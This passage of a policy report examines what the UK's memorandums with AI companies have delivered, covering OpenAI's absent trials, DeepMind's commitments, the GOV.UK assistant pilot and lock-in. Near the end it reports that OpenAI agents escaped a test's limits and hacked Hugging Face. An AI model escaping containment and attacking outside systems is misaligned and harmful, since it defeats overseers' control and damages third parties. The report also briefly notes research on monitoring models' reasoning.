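Two similar projects are easy to confuse with Anthropic's pilot. The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government services. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots, according to the service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The government's in-house AI incubator will build tools for young jobseekers in the Liverpool area, starting in January 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026).

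### OpenAI and the missing trials

OpenAI and DSIT agreed to look for uses of AI across government and business, and for ways to deliver the infrastructure in the AI Opportunities Action Plan. They might also set up a programme to share technical information. At the same time, OpenAI announced that it would expand its London office, which already had more than 100 staff. ElevenLabs announced a similar expansion a year later.

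By March 2026, DSIT had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI". UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) traces this finding to a freedom of information request from Valliance, a consultancy, though The Next Web credited it to an investigation by Computing. The memorandum was eight months old when the news came out, although UKTN said seven. Valliance had also asked which problems the government had prioritised and when the public might see some value, according to Lagonsin's *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (2026).

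DSIT's answer covered only its own trials under the memorandum. The government was already using OpenAI's models elsewhere before the signing, and those earlier uses can't be results of the memorandum. On the day of the signing, OpenAI (2025) listed a chatbot that gave small businesses advice from GOV.UK, and several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant. DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* gives the example of Consult, which used GPT-4o to sort responses to public consultations.

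In July 2025 a DSIT spokesperson responded to critics by telling Computing that any purchase would follow "the usual robust processes", and Narayan gave no agreed targets when answering an MP in March 2026. Neither side appears to have announced a trial under the OpenAI memorandum since then.

OpenAI links two later developments to the memorandum. *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* connects the company's aim of building up British AI capability with a new option for customers to store their data in the UK. Sam Altman, the chief executive, adds that civil servants are using ChatGPT to improve public services.

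The other development is Stargate UK, a data-centre project with Nvidia and the British company Nscale. *Introducing Stargate UK* says OpenAI would "explore" using up to 8,000 specialised AI chips in early 2026, and might later use 31,000. That would be a substantial result, but the plan is no firmer than the memorandum it followed.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's memorandum contains the most promises that an outsider could check. The company "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini, its AI model, based on England's national curriculum. British scientists "will receive priority access" to its research tools, including AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. DeepMind would also give AISI priority access to its most advanced models.

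The clearest result was a separate research agreement between AISI and Google DeepMind, which followed immediately. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes the agreement's provisions for shared data and joint publications. The first research subjects included AI's effect on the economy and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The two organisations had already worked together for two years.

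Claridge (2025) reported in *UK Government partners with Google on AI deal* that DeepMind was also due to open an automated research laboratory in the UK during 2026, with human researchers in charge. Many of the commitments were understandably still in their early phases in February 2026. By December the memorandum was one year into its three-year term, so Parliament could reasonably expect a fuller answer.

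### Nvidia, Cohere and Synthesia

Nvidia's memorandum covers research rather than public services. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025), the company intends to give a group of universities software, computing power and training to study AI in telecoms, including 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. DSIT left resources and timelines to later agreements, and public evidence of what followed is hard to find. Nvidia's role in Stargate UK isn't evidence of progress under the memorandum, because that project is for running OpenAI's models rather than improving phone networks.

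Cohere and DSIT agreed to explore AI tools for civil servants, possibly with pilots by the Government Digital Service. Cohere also promised to give its latest models and expert help to researchers on two government fellowship programmes, and to exchange good practice on defence. No public result is clearly linked to the agreement. Its purpose may have been partly diplomatic, since Canada signed its own memorandum with Cohere as part of a set of announcements with the UK, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*.

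Synthesia's memorandum was only six months old by December, so the lack of visible results means less. The company agreed to explore how the public sector could use AI video for training, to help with the government's AI Skills Hub and to share evidence about which kinds of training work. The date under the signatures is 8 June 2025, a year too early, which suggests that officials prepared the text in a hurry.

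### How the wording differs

The ElevenLabs memorandum is closest to Cohere's. Both have sections on public sector adoption, AI security and talent, and both use the phrase "cultivate homegrown" for British AI specialists. Cohere's talent section also specifies two fellowship programmes and what the company would give the fellows, but the ElevenLabs memorandum has no equivalent.

| Company | Projects or products in the text | Information sharing | Infrastructure |
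|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models | Research with AISI | AI supply chain, in general terms |
| Nvidia | AI Aerial and two support programmes | Research findings | Computing for telecoms research |
| Cohere | Two government fellowship programmes | Good practice on defence | None |
| OpenAI | AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | Possible new programme with AISI | A whole section |
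| Google DeepMind | Gemini for Government and four science tools | More exchange with AISI | Automated laboratories |
| Synthesia | AI Skills Hub and AI Skills Boost | Evidence on effective training | None |
| ElevenLabs | Controlled studies of AI voices | Expertise on accessible services | None |

The only specific project in ElevenLabs' memorandum is the studies of AI voices, which were already under way. The memorandum doesn't mention any of the company's products, whereas DeepMind's provides for the company to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, which is close to putting a sales pitch in an official document.

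More detailed memoranda have not reliably produced more results. Anthropic and DSIT promised only to explore better online services, but that led to a project. Nvidia's memorandum lists six kinds of research support but has no clear public result. This may be because the Government Digital Service already wanted an assistant for GOV.UK, and the action plan gave it a way to go from learning about the technology to buying it. Seven agreements are too few to be sure, and Anthropic has had the most time to deliver.

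### Privileged access and lock-in

One objection to memorandums is that they let a company influence what the government buys. The GOV.UK assistant is some evidence for this, because DSIT learned about AI agents from its partner companies and then ran a competition aimed at companies of the same kind. Anthropic was the only one of the seven that had signed a memorandum when DSIT first approached the market. But Cohere and OpenAI had also signed by the time the tender opened, so a memorandum no longer set Anthropic apart from its likely rivals.

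Little information about the competition is public. In March 2026 the official record of the purchase, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), still contained no award notice and so didn't give the number of bids. DSIT probably didn't have to publish a notice, because most of the Procurement Act's rules don't apply to a contract worth £0. The government therefore disclosed less about a national assistant than it would about an ordinary purchase of office software.

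The price also limited who could bid. If the pilot needed five engineers for a year at £200,000 each, a large AI company could treat the £1 million as the cost of winning a famous customer, but a small one might not be able to afford it. techUK acknowledged that unpaid work would limit participation, yet DSIT's notice described the contract as particularly suitable for small businesses and charities.

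Personal links have added to the suspicion. Matt Clifford, who helped Starmer with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Onwurah to Narayan, called this a "clear conflict of interest". The appointment became public months after Anthropic won the pilot, so it is not evidence that the competition was unfair, but it gives the government another reason to publish how it chose the winner.

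The evidence on lock-in is more favourable to the government. When OpenAI signed in July 2025, Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* noted that ministers could still accept an offer from Anthropic, which they did six months later. Engadget also warned that regulators who depended on a company's tools might favour it in policy decisions, a risk that would grow with use of the tools, with or without a memorandum.

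The unpaid pilot is more likely than the memorandum to make the government dependent on Anthropic. By the end of the pilot, Anthropic will know the government's systems better than any competitor does, and even if civil servants can maintain the assistant, it may still need Claude to run. The government could find out how dependent it is by testing the assistant with another company's model before agreeing to pay for a wider service.

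### Publicity without delivery

Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of Valliance, argued after the OpenAI disclosure that the UK had plenty of ambition and spending but that "the issue is in delivery". His firm is an AI consultancy and could benefit if organisations decided they needed help. But he has a point, because three of the six other memorandums have no clear public result, and OpenAI's had led to no DSIT trials after eight months. Ministers announced all of these agreements before they had produced any results.

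The public learned about the missing trials because a private company asked, which suggests that Parliament's oversight of these agreements is weak. Ministers can sign them without a vote and have no duty to report on them, so MPs need to know what to ask for. An annual statement listing the trials, publications and contracts that followed each memorandum would take officials perhaps a few days to write.

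Wayne Holmes, who studies AI and education at University College London, called it "just crazy" to sign a memorandum with an AI company at all. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a campaign group, warned that public data would be very valuable to OpenAI. The memorandum gave OpenAI no such data, so her warning is more relevant to later projects such as the GOV.UK assistant, which will remember what jobseekers tell it about their lives.

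### What the government gets in return

Supporters of the memorandums can point to cooperation on safety. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave its researchers in-depth access, including to non-public details of their safeguards. In December 2026, AISI was still testing the most capable models before their release, according to *USA*, a written question and answer in Parliament (Reed and Elmore, 2026). This access is valuable because a government that sees only finished products can't warn people in advance.

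The memorandums were only partly responsible for these results, because Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and ElevenLabs were all working with AISI before they signed with DSIT. The texts mostly contain promises to continue or expand that work. A chief executive's signature may help researchers when a company is slow to answer, but the company can still withdraw.

That weakness became more serious in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah's committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The OpenAI memorandum mentions sharing information about risks but creates no duty to report an incident. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their technology (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence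 Policy*). He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

Early access to technology is a reasonable argument for DeepMind's agreement, which promises scientists tools they might otherwise get later. The argument is weaker for ElevenLabs, because any department can buy its ordinary products. Early access also helps only if researchers use the tools. If the government published how many British researchers had used DeepMind's tools because of the memorandum, outsiders could judge whether "priority" access had made a difference.

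None of the memorandums commits the government to spend anything, as DSIT (2025) pointed out when it announced the DeepMind agreement, but officials still spend time on them, and free projects need paid work around them. In January 2026, as Anthropic's selection became public, DSIT (2026) hired Mthree Corporate Consulting under a £99,000 contract for two months of engineering on "GOV.UK Agents", which is very probably the programme Anthropic was selected for. Running the assistant for millions of people would cost far more, and the government will have to decide whether to pay for that when the unpaid pilot ends, by April 2027 according to the tender's timetable.
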